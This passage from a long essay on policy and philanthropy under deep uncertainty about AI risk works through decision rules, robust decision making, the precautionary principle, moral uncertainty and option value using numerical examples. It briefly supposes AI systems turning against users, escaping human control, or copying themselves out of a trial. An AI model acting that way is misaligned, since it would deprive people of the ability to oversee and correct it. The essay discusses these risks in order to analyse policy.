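- An emergency restriction on AI development costs 300 points, mostly in lost benefits, and removes 80% of the risk.

If the risk is 1%, the moderate programme has an expected loss of 15 + 0.7 × 100 = 85 points. The other losses follow in the same way:

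| Policy | Loss if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little action | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Moderate programme | 22 | 85 | 715 |
| Emergency restriction | 302 | 320 | 500 |

Each policy is the best one at some level of risk. To compare expected losses, the government needs a probability for each column. Suppose a sceptic gives the columns 90%, 9% and 1%, and a worried adviser gives them 10%, 20% and 70%. They will recommend opposite policies. Three other rules need no probabilities:

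- Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad.
- Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest possible regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best policy for that level of risk. At a risk of 10%, the moderate programme has a regret of 715 − 500 = 215.
- Satisficing means setting an acceptable loss and choosing the policy that stays within it at the most levels of risk.

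| Rule | Little action | Moderate programme | Emergency restriction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, sceptic | 28 | 35 | 306 | Little action |
| Expected loss, worried adviser | 721 | 520 | 444 | Restriction |
| Maximin (worst loss) | 1,000 | 715 | 500 | Restriction |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 500 | 215 | 292 | Moderate programme |
| Satisficing, limit of 90 points | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Moderate programme |

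Satisficing can lead to any of the three policies. With a limit of 500 points, only the restriction is acceptable at every level of risk. With a limit of 20, little action is the only policy that is ever acceptable.

Leaving out probabilities also gives a lot of power to whoever picks the scenarios. If the analysts add a column for the worried group's estimate of a 20% risk, the moderate programme's largest regret rises to 715 and minimax regret favours the restriction. If they instead drop the 10% column because they find it far-fetched, maximin favours the moderate programme.

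The catastrophe could still happen under any of the policies, which creates a further difficulty for maximin. If it did happen, the total loss would be 10,000 points with little action, 10,015 with the moderate programme and 10,300 with the restriction. A government that applied maximin to final outcomes rather than to levels of risk would therefore choose little action. Maximin applied this way would support strict measures only if they made the catastrophe impossible.

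### Testing policies against many futures

Lempert and his colleagues developed a method called robust decision making, which uses computer models to find the weaknesses of a policy. Its purpose, as Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes it, is to produce better decisions and not better predictions. It has five steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, the policies they could adopt and the things they are unsure about, and agree on a model that connects them.
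2. Analysts run the model for each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without deciding which are likely.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They compare how the policies perform under those conditions and what each one costs.
5. They revise the policies, often by adding warning signs to watch for and actions to take if the signs appear, and test them again.

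In the example above, suppose the moderate programme counts as failing if it loses over 100 points more than the best policy would have. It then fails if the risk is above 7.7%, or above 5.5% if the programme turns out to remove only a tenth of the risk. The sceptic and the worried adviser can now argue about whether the risk might be above 5.5%, and what evidence would show it, without having to agree on a probability for every level of risk.

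The government might revise the programme by spending another 10 points on preparing to impose the restriction quickly. Suppose there are no false alarms and, if the risk is 10%, a clear warning has a 50% chance of arriving in time. The loss at that risk then falls from 715 to 625, and the policy's largest regret falls from 215 to 125. This improvement depends on getting a warning in time, which is far from certain with AI.

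The US Bureau of Reclamation has used the method on the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Planners there face an unexpectedly long drought, a wide range of forecasts for both river flow and demand, and users with conflicting priorities, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). In a study completed in 2012, the bureau and seven states combined many projections of river flow with six of demand and two of how the dams would operate. They simulated the resulting 23,508 futures up to 2060.

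One goal was to keep the water level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The analysts found that existing policy was likely to fail if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep.) The planners then tested packages of conservation, reuse and desalination in which new projects began only when reservoir levels or recent flows dropped below set points.

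Carrying out every project regardless of conditions meant investing too much if the future was wet, and keeping to existing policy meant investing too little if it was dry. The staged packages did better across the range of futures, although none was best in all of them. The states still had to decide how much they would pay for a more reliable supply. In a 2015 follow-up, Evan Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%, the packages would probably be inadequate and the region would need more drastic changes. So the planners still had to consider probability, but only to judge whether the chance of a severe decline was above or below that threshold.

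Analysts can also combine probabilities with rules that don't use them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of the models economists use to link emissions, warming and growth. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each version, then uses minimax regret across versions because there is no consensus on which is right. This approach favours cutting emissions faster.

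### Using the method for AI

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) used robust decision making to test 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures. The futures differed in how quickly automation spread and how much it raised productivity. All the best packages strongly encouraged improvements to processes that were already automated. Whether governments should also encourage the automation of new tasks depended mostly on how hard those tasks were to automate and how fast automation would spread without help.

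Sytsma's study is about growth and inequality. Catastrophes are harder to simulate, because no model of how people might lose control of AI is nearly as well tested as a model of reservoirs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests a method that relies less on simulation. Governments would write a broad set of AI scenarios and work out which capabilities each would require. Since they could not afford all of these, they would give priority to capabilities that are useful in many scenarios and to cheap protection against the worst ones. The United States and Britain already plan for other emergencies this way.

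*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises planners to spend less time debating exact probabilities and more on scenarios for which they are badly prepared. It argues that plans for hard cases often work in easier ones too. This is plausible for skills such as emergency response, but not for emergency restrictions, which would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit if the risk turned out to be low.

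### Whether good enough is good enough

Users of robust decision making often look for a policy that gives acceptable results in as many futures as possible, a rule known as robust satisficing. In "Tough Enough?" (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad consider one defence of this rule that comes from voting theory. If each future is a voter, robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing doesn't require anyone to say how likely each future is, just as approval voting doesn't require anyone to compare the strength of different voters' preferences.

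Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether the rule implicitly relies on probabilities. A policy that works in 90% of the futures considered is safe only if those futures are together likely. In the example above, suppose a policy is acceptable when its loss is within 10 points of the best available. Each of the three policies is then acceptable at exactly one level of risk. If the analysts add a scenario with a risk of 0.05%, little action is acceptable in two scenarios and the other policies in one each. If they add 20% instead, the restriction comes out ahead. Counting scenarios treats them as equally important, which is hard to justify when the analysts could have divided up the possibilities differently.

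Their other worry is that satisficing, or settling for an acceptable result, doesn't by itself give a reason to choose between two policies that are acceptable in the same futures, even if one does better in all of them. A government could instead look for the most robust policy, but it would need a way to measure robustness, and different measures can rank policies differently. Satisficing is easier to defend as a way to discard weak policies than as a way to choose between the ones that remain.

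### Precaution when there are dangers on both sides

Many people respond to deep uncertainty with the precautionary principle. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to this mild version, but stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

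Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option when there are dangers on both sides. For example, developing advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but halting it could delay medicines that would save millions of lives, and enforcing the halt might require dangerous concentrations of power. A government that had to avoid any step that might do serious harm could neither allow the development nor stop it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

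Suppose that, in the earlier example, the emergency restriction also carried a 5% chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship as bad as the catastrophe. This would add 500 points to its loss at every level of risk. Its worst loss would rise to 1,000 points, the same as for little action, and maximin would favour the moderate programme instead.

Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which regulators may take special measures to prevent a catastrophic worst case when they cannot estimate its probability reliably. They should look for cheap measures and consider the dangers that those measures create. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation but names four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is either fairly probable or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support preventing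 it anyway. The other two are fat-tailed risks and Knightian uncertainty. Even then, Sunstein advises caution if precaution would be very expensive or would give up a chance of enormous benefits, which many people think AI offers.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson is more favourable to the rule. Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that governments should disregard numerical estimates of the risk, noting that regulators have long acted on dangers they could not measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. When a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson argues, regulators should use maximin and regulate. But deciding whether a risk is nontrivial takes at least a rough judgement of its probability, and the sceptics and the worried group might not agree on that either. Tokson also accepts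 that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits it prevented were likely to outweigh the harms. Tokson recommends a Californian bill with basic safety requirements for developers, which is much closer to the moderate programme than to the restriction that maximin selects in the example.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that an agency can seriously distort its comparison of costs and benefits if it leaves out catastrophes because nobody can give them a probability.

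### Why risk aversion can point either way

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of caution that can be used to check whether a cautious person should put preventing extinction first. Someone who follows it starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse person, the weight is smaller than the probability, such as the probability squared.

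Suppose survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, and a policy raises the chance of survival from 99% to 99.1%. The policy's expected value is 0.1. If we represent caution about outcomes by squaring the probability of survival, the policy is worth 100 × (0.991² − 0.99²), or about 0.2. So if extinction is the worst thing that can happen, this caution nearly doubles the value of preventing it.

A donor who is cautious about how much good their own gift does may reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose $1 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of saving a billion lives, for an expected million lives saved. If the donor squares the probability to reflect their caution, this falls to 1,000, far fewer than the 250,000 lives that the same money would save if spent on malaria nets. In "How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?" (2022), Buchak examines such choices between a small certain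 good and a large unlikely one. She also shows that caution can be a reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

Extinction may not be the worst possible outcome, either. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in "Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?" (2024), considers futures in which vast numbers of people live in misery. Suppose that if humanity survives there is a 20% chance of a wonderful future worth 100, a 10% chance of a terrible one worth −100, and a 70% chance of one whose value is close to zero by comparison. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20 − 10 = 10, so survival is better. With squared probabilities it is

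−100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.2² × 100 = −15

and extinction is better. Few people would accept that conclusion, and some will take it as a reason to reject this kind of risk aversion, or to reject the practice of adding up well-being across everyone who will ever live. Someone who keeps both has a strong reason to work on making terrible futures less likely, which is not the same as making humanity more likely to survive.

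### Not knowing whether an act helps

All of these rules assume that the government knows roughly what each policy does. Greaves questions this in "Cluelessness" (2016). Even helping someone across a road changes the traffic slightly, which can change who meets whom and eventually who is born. Such effects could be enormous, but there is no more reason to expect them to be bad than good, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. Greaves is more concerned about cases with specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make AI easier to sell, which would speed up the race to build it, or easier for a dictator to control.

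Suppose we can say only that a grant changes the probability of extinction by somewhere between an increase of one in 10 million and a decrease of two in 10 million. If there are 10¹⁴ lives to come, the grant's expected effect ranges from 10 million lives lost to 20 million saved. If there are 10²⁴, both figures are 10 billion times larger. A larger number of future lives greatly strengthens the argument from future lives, but here it doesn't help show whether the grant is a good idea.

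In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Mogensen considers a rule that permits any option unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Applied to the three AI policies, this rule permits both little action and the emergency restriction if the sceptic's and the worried adviser's probabilities both count as reasonable. Mogensen argues that, because the indirect effects of charity are so uncertain, such a rule may not even support the usual view that an excellent malaria charity is a better choice than one that grants wishes to sick children.

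The objection undermines the claim that AI risk comes first, but it doesn't put anything else first, since preventing malaria deaths also has long-term effects that nobody can trace. Its strength depends on whether reasonable estimates of a measure's effect fall on both sides of zero, which is doubtful for some measures. For example, a network that detects new pathogens could conceivably increase the risk of extinction, but it is much easier to explain how it would reduce that risk.

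### Policies that help whatever AI turns out to be

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control of it. They also expect disagreement with those who fear superintelligence to continue. They think a compromise between the two views will not work, because a measure against one danger can increase another. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many users exposed to the same flaws.

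They want governments to prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. They call their overall approach resilience, meaning action taken now to limit the damage from later shocks, and sort the policies into four groups:

- general protection for society, such as support for a free press and fair labour markets;
- groundwork for later defences, such as research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency from developers;
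- direct measures that would help in any case, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release models openly.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people with very different views can agree on the first three groups. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty. They compare an AI that turns against its users to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question, and they think research could likewise show whether the AI danger is real. The comparison is optimistic because the danger from AI, unlike an asteroid's orbit, depends on what companies build next.

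The main reply is that policies acceptable to everyone may be too weak. If the risk is 10% and these policies remove a tenth of it, the remaining 9% still means 720 million expected deaths among people now alive. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk intolerable, so they would be unlikely to accept 9%. Requiring that a policy do no harm if its assumptions are wrong also rules out almost any expensive precaution, however likely the catastrophe. Minimax regret is less restrictive, because it counts the harm of doing too little as well as of doing too much. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) raises a related concern about demanding too much evidence before regulating.

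Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously pursue the fourth group of measures for now and be ready to change course. But they acknowledge that these measures could do harm if their view of superintelligence is wrong, and a government cannot recall an openly released model once people have downloaded it. A supporter of restrictions could defend an emergency halt in the same way, as a policy that is right on one view of AI and harmful on the other. Robustness alone therefore doesn't justify choosing open release over a halt, and Narayanan and Kapoor are also relying on their judgement that superintelligence is unlikely.

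A policy can have broad support without being mild. Bullock (2026) argues that measures to preserve a government's future choices are better than the status quo under most worldviews, and regards strict liability for some AI harms, with compulsory insurance, as compatible with those measures. The second criterion in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, cheap protection against the most severe futures, would add measures that are useful only if the pessimists are right, such as an emergency plan for shutting down data centres. Sceptics could accept such a plan because it costs little, although it would do nothing about a catastrophe that nobody noticed in time.

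## Uncertainty about which moral view is right

Two officials could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing extinction, because they hold different moral views. A single official may also be unsure which view is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax will do but doesn't know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive today.

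### How bad extinction is on different views

Suppose a donor can spend $1 billion on either malaria nets or AI safety work. The nets would save 250,000 lives. Greaves and MacAskill guess that the safety work would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000.

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. If 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, the AI work saves an expected billion of them, which makes it 4,000 times as good as the nets on this view.

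On person-affecting views, bringing people into existence does not benefit them, so extinction does not harm those who are never born. A catastrophe that caused extinction would still kill 8 billion people. On these views, the AI work saves an expected 80,000 lives, about a third as many as the nets. It costs $12,500 per life saved, far less than the $10 million that some governments pay. One supporter of this view in *Discussion Thread* thought preventing nuclear war was very important, but would not consider it a great catastrophe if humanity died out because people had fewer children.

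A person-affecting view can favour speeding up AI. About 60 million people die every year, or 0.75% of those alive. Suppose safe advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths. On this view, a one-year delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For a total utilitarian who expects 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering the risk by one in a million would be more than enough to justify the delay.

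Other views fall in between. Average utilitarians think new people improve the world only if they are better off than the average of those who came before. Someone could also think that each extra happy life adds less value the more happy people have already lived.

For people who care only about reducing suffering, extinction is not bad in itself, and it might be better than a future full of misery. When asked why they did not try to make extinction more likely, one participant in the discussion replied that it would be hard to do without lying or killing. Extinction also might not reduce suffering. Wild animals might go on suffering for millions of years, and an AI that replaced humanity could create digital minds and treat them as badly as people treat farm animals. Someone with this view might therefore still work on AI, but mainly to prevent such outcomes.

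Others believe justice requires helping the worst off first. Suppose saving someone in extreme poverty counts three times as much as saving anyone else, and a tenth of humanity is that poor. A life saved from extinction then counts for 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, while a life saved by a net counts for 3. If only living people matter, this weighting makes the nets about eight times as good as the AI work, instead of three times.

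People may also have duties to past generations, who made sacrifices in the hope that their descendants would benefit. Ord's chain of 10,000 generations is an argument of this kind. Such a duty gives a reason to prevent extinction even if future people have no claim to be born, and unlike the person-affecting view, it implies that a peaceful end through childlessness would be wrong. But the duty does not grow stronger with the number of people who could live in the future, and it does not determine how much to spend.

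A person does not have to be a total utilitarian to give extinction risk high priority. The deaths of 8 billion people would be an enormous loss under person-affecting views, duties to the worst off and ordinary rules against killing. But only total utilitarianism and similar views imply that extinction would be thousands of times worse than those deaths alone.

### Weighing views by their stakes

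By default, MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. For each option, the donor multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by their confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. They pick the option with the highest total.

Suppose the donor is 95% confident in a person-affecting view and 5% confident in total utilitarianism:

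| | Person-affecting view (95%) | Total utilitarianism (5%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| AI safety | 80,000 | 1 billion | 50 million |

The AI work comes out ahead by a factor of 200, although the donor is 95% sure that the nets are better. It would still come out ahead if the donor's confidence in total utilitarianism were only 0.02%. If 10²⁴ lives were at stake, a confidence of one in 50 trillion would be enough. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under an approach like this, anyone with any confidence at all in a reckless theory must act recklessly.

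This kind of reasoning can also favour causes other than preventing extinction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine someone who is almost sure that insects cannot feel anything. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that an insect's suffering matters as much as a human's, insects outweigh living people by more than a thousand to one. Someone who followed this reasoning might give nearly everything to a project they believed was almost certainly worthless.

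### Putting theories on the same scale

The calculation for the donor assumes that saving a living person is worth the same on both views. Suppose the donor instead assumes that preventing extinction is worth the same on both, say a million points. The AI work is then worth 10 points on either view. The nets are worth about 31 points on the person-affecting view, because they save 250,000 of the 8 billion lives that extinction would destroy, and almost nothing on the total view. Their expected choiceworthiness is about 30 points, three times that of the AI work. The donor holds the same moral beliefs in both calculations and changes only the unit for comparing the views.

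In 2018, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) described a similar reversal. On one view, a chicken's life matters at least 1% as much as a human's, and on another it does not matter at all. If value is measured in human lives, a 10% chance that the first view is right gives a chicken's life an expected weight of at least 0.1%, which is enough for work on farm animals to take priority. If value is measured in chicken lives, a human life is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view but an astronomical number on the second, so work on humans takes priority.

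For the donor, it seems more natural to give saving a living person the same value on both views, since they disagree mainly about people who do not exist yet. Other theories have less in common. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) ask how anyone could compare the wrongness of eating pork under a theory that forbids it absolutely with a small loss of welfare under utilitarianism.

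One solution, variance normalisation, gives every theory equal influence before the donor's confidence in each is taken into account. For each theory, the donor subtracts the average score from every option's score and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. They then weight each option's results by their confidence in each theory and add them up. With only two options, every theory's scores become 1 and −1, so our donor follows the view they think more likely and buys nets. With more options, the stakes also matter, because a theory can rate two options as almost equal and a third as much worse.

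But an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally and receives four proposals. One is to inject rats with large numbers of random chemicals for migraine research. With equal confidence in the two views, variance normalisation gives these scores:

| Proposal | If all species matter | If only humans matter | Combined score without the rat study | With it |
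|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | −0.20 | 0.75 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | −1.36 |

Adding the rat study moves cash transfers ahead of disease eradication. The study's very low score stretches the scale of the all-species view, which shrinks the differences between the other three options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would fix this by ignoring any option that some other option matches or beats on every view. Gustafsson points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that, across a series of decisions, variance normalisation can also recommend choices that are worse than the opposite choices on every theory the person finds plausible.

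### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that moral theories have delegates in a parliament. In Newberry and Ord's version:

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, so our donor has 95 for the person-affecting view and five for total utilitarianism.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one question for votes on another, or propose compromises.
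3. They vote in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes.
4. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

The false belief protects minorities. If the 95 delegates knew that the largest group would win, they could ignore the other five. Because they instead think there is a 5% chance that all the money will go to AI safety, they have a reason to offer a compromise. The delegates are imaginary, so Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the delegates never find out.

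A theory gets no extra delegates for having enormous stakes, which makes the parliament less vulnerable to fanaticism. But the parliament's decisions can be inconsistent. If the donor is equally confident in three theories, different two-thirds majorities might prefer nets to AI safety, AI safety to animal welfare, and animal welfare to nets. Considering all the donor's decisions together would avoid a series of choices that is worse than some alternative according to every theory, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would decide.

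Governments might also find the moral parliament useful, since their citizens actually hold different moral views. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) examines how moral uncertainty should affect judgements about which laws are justified.

### Bargaining over the budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the parliament's unspecified negotiations with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. The donor starts with a fallback, the result if the theories' imaginary representatives fail to agree. For two theories, they then choose the option that maximises

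(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u is the option's choiceworthiness on each theory, d is the choiceworthiness of the fallback and p is the donor's confidence in the theory. Multiplying every value on one theory, including the fallback's, by the same positive number does not change which option wins, so the donor never has to compare stakes between theories.

Suppose our donor can divide the $1 billion in any proportion and every dollar spent on a cause does the same amount of good. The fallback could be the worst available result on each view, or it could be spending nothing. The table shows the share that goes to AI safety:

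| Confidence in total utilitarianism | Expected choiceworthiness | Bargaining, fallback is the worst result | Bargaining, fallback is spending nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 7% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 74% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Suppose a donor is unsure whether total utilitarianism or a person-affecting view is right, and must divide money between AI safety and another cause. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which weights each view's valuation by the donor's confidence in it, gives everything to one cause if each dollar does as much good as the last, though diminishing returns could produce a split. Bargaining treats the moral views as negotiators, and the result depends on the fallback if they fail to agree. If the fallback is the worst result, the money is divided in proportion to the donor's confidence in each view. If the fallback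 is spending nothing, AI safety gets more, and it gets everything once the donor is about 68% confident in total utilitarianism. The person-affecting view has a weak bargaining position here because even the AI work saves an expected 80,000 living people, which is much better than nothing. Bargaining therefore does not guarantee a split, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no clearly correct fallback.

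They also point out that this method treats a split as no better than a lottery. A donor who splits the money 5:95 should be equally happy with a lottery that has a 5% chance of giving the whole budget to AI safety. Most people who want to divide their donations would probably object to this.

The result also depends on which decisions the donor considers together. In another of their examples, Jenny is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to give $1 million to preventing extinction or to homeless people, and whether to kill one person or let two die. If she considers the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should fund the work on extinction and refuse to kill, because she then follows each theory on the question where its stakes are higher. A donor could therefore spend a whole charitable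 budget according to a view they hold with modest confidence, in return for following other views elsewhere.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness on normalised scales. They think the best reason to disagree is that bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism.

A simpler approach, published by the Happier Lives Institute, divides the donor's resources between theories and spends each share according to that theory. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which representatives of the theories receive shares in proportion to the donor's confidence in each theory and then bargain with each other.

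### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving uses a less formal version of this idea, called worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs, about facts and methods as well as values, that favour a certain kind of giving. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) begins with the case against the approach. By its rough figures, campaigns to free hens from cages improved a year of a hen's life for about 1/10,000 of the cost of saving a year of human life. If giving based on one worldview does 10,000 times as much good as the alternatives when that worldview is right, then even a 1% chance that it is right seems to justify giving it all the funding.

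Besides diminishing returns, Karnofsky gave a moral reason for dividing the money. If people who care about different causes made an agreement before knowing which of them would be rich, they might decide that whoever got the money would fund everyone's causes. He thought that in fields such as AI risk, ten times as much money might do only about twice as much good. A rich person who gave their own cause a tenth of the money would then still achieve about half of what they could have, while the others would gain a great deal. Karnofsky also argued that working on several causes would make the organisation useful to more donors.

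In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half of its funds to work for the long-term future and about 10% to straightforward charity, mostly GiveWell's recommendations. It also wanted a substantial budget for farm animals. Each pot would have its own standard for judging grants, but deals between pots would be possible. Suppose work on hens normally does the equivalent of five years of benefit to humans per dollar, and health charities provide one year per $500. Then a new treatment offers two years per dollar. A single ranking would still favour the hens, but Open Philanthropy thought it should fund the treatment, because it was an extraordinary opportunity on one worldview and the other would lose relatively little by it.

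Total giving has since grown quickly. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). More than $400 million went to improving the lives of people and farm animals (Coefficient Giving, *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025*, 2026). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists 2025 commitments of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and $65 million for biosecurity. By September 2026, Coefficient had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity that year and expected to give at least $1 billion to AI safety.

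Global health received a similar increase. GiveWell had reported that its original $175 million for 2026 would be a little over 10% of Coefficient's giving that year. In July, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off surge to $1 billion. Coefficient's main reason was that it expected much more charitable money to become available later. Another was that safe advanced AI could make the world so much richer that people would need less health aid. Berger also considers the money a modest form of worldview diversification, but a colleague thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for that. The surge is therefore weak evidence of how much confidence Coefficient has in each worldview.

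*Eric Dalva's quick takes* criticises the decision, arguing that, for a wide range of beliefs, donations to fields such as AI and biosecurity have a much higher expected return over ten years.

### Rethink Priorities' models

Rethink Priorities has built models that let donors test their own assumptions. Its cross-cause model, released in 2023, repeatedly simulates the effects of projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk, using different inputs. The estimates for existential risk varied by several orders of magnitude. They depended heavily on the size of future populations and on a few simulations with extreme results.

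In related work on risk aversion, Rethink Priorities estimated that cage-free campaigns prevented more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as malaria nets under almost every attitude to risk it considered. That result depends on the group's estimates of how much chickens can suffer, so a donor who gives animals no moral weight would reject it.

A later tool simulates a moral parliament. Users set their confidence in several worldviews, rate projects under each, and compare decision rules, including expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining. As with the donor's $1 billion, the same moral beliefs can produce very different budgets under different rules.

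### What a split gives up

Judged by any one worldview, splitting a budget among causes usually does less good than spending it all on the best one. The size of the loss depends on how quickly returns diminish. Karnofsky estimates that a cause given a tenth of the money still achieves half as much as it would with all of it. If returns are constant, it achieves only a tenth as much, so a total utilitarian who thinks AI safety could absorb the whole budget at constant returns has a strong objection to splitting it.

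Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets can miss changes that every worldview would welcome, which is a problem even for people who accept the split. Suppose a $20 million vaccine project is worth as much as $15 million of ordinary grants on a health worldview, and the same on a long-term one. Neither team would fund it alone, but if each paid $10 million, both would gain. Sempere accepts that trades between worldviews could probably fix this, but says someone has to find and carry out the trades, which takes more comparison between fields. He considers such fixes hacks and suspects that the whole approach has deeper problems.

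Coefficient Giving admits that its approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". It accepts this because it doubts that losses under different worldviews can be added up on a common scale. This is a reasonable reply to someone who assumes that a particular worldview is correct, since the funder is unsure which one is. But the lack of a common scale does not excuse missing a trade that every worldview favours, because recognising such a trade doesn't require one.

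## Irreversible outcomes and the value of keeping options open

A government that prepares an emergency restriction on AI without imposing it can still impose it later or decide that it is unnecessary. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for cases such as building on a wilderness, which destroys it permanently, while leaving it alone allows people to build later. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. All three concluded that when an act cannot be undone and better information is coming, comparing average costs and benefits makes acting now look better than it is.

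### When waiting pays

A country can deploy a new technology now, gaining 10 if it is safe and losing 20 if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 30%, so deploying now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, compared with 0 for never deploying.

The country could instead wait a year while researchers find out whether the technology is safe, and deploy it only if it is. The delay lowers the gain from 10 to 9, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3. Waiting reduces the average gain by 0.7 but avoids an average loss of 6.

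The table shows how far each assumption has to change, with the others fixed, before deploying at once becomes the better choice:

| Assumption | Deploying at once is better if |
|---|---|
| The chance of harm is 30% | it is below 5% |
| The gain falls to 9 during the wait | it falls below 1.4 |
| Researchers always detect a harmful technology | they have less than a 12% chance of detecting it |
| Harm costs 20 because nobody can withdraw the technology | the country can withdraw it and lose less than 2.3 |

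Waiting also achieves little if a rival will deploy the technology anyway and everyone will suffer the harm.

Sometimes people can learn about a technology only by using it. In that case, the country could try it at a tenth of full scale and expand a year later if nothing goes wrong. This plan is worth 0.7 × (1 + 8.1) − 0.3 × 2 = 5.8, nearly as much as waiting for perfect research. But the calculation assumes that a small trial can do only a little harm, which is reasonable for a new medicine but less so for an AI that might copy itself out of the trial.

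### A model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a model of a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have switched cannot go back, and a more powerful technology does more damage.

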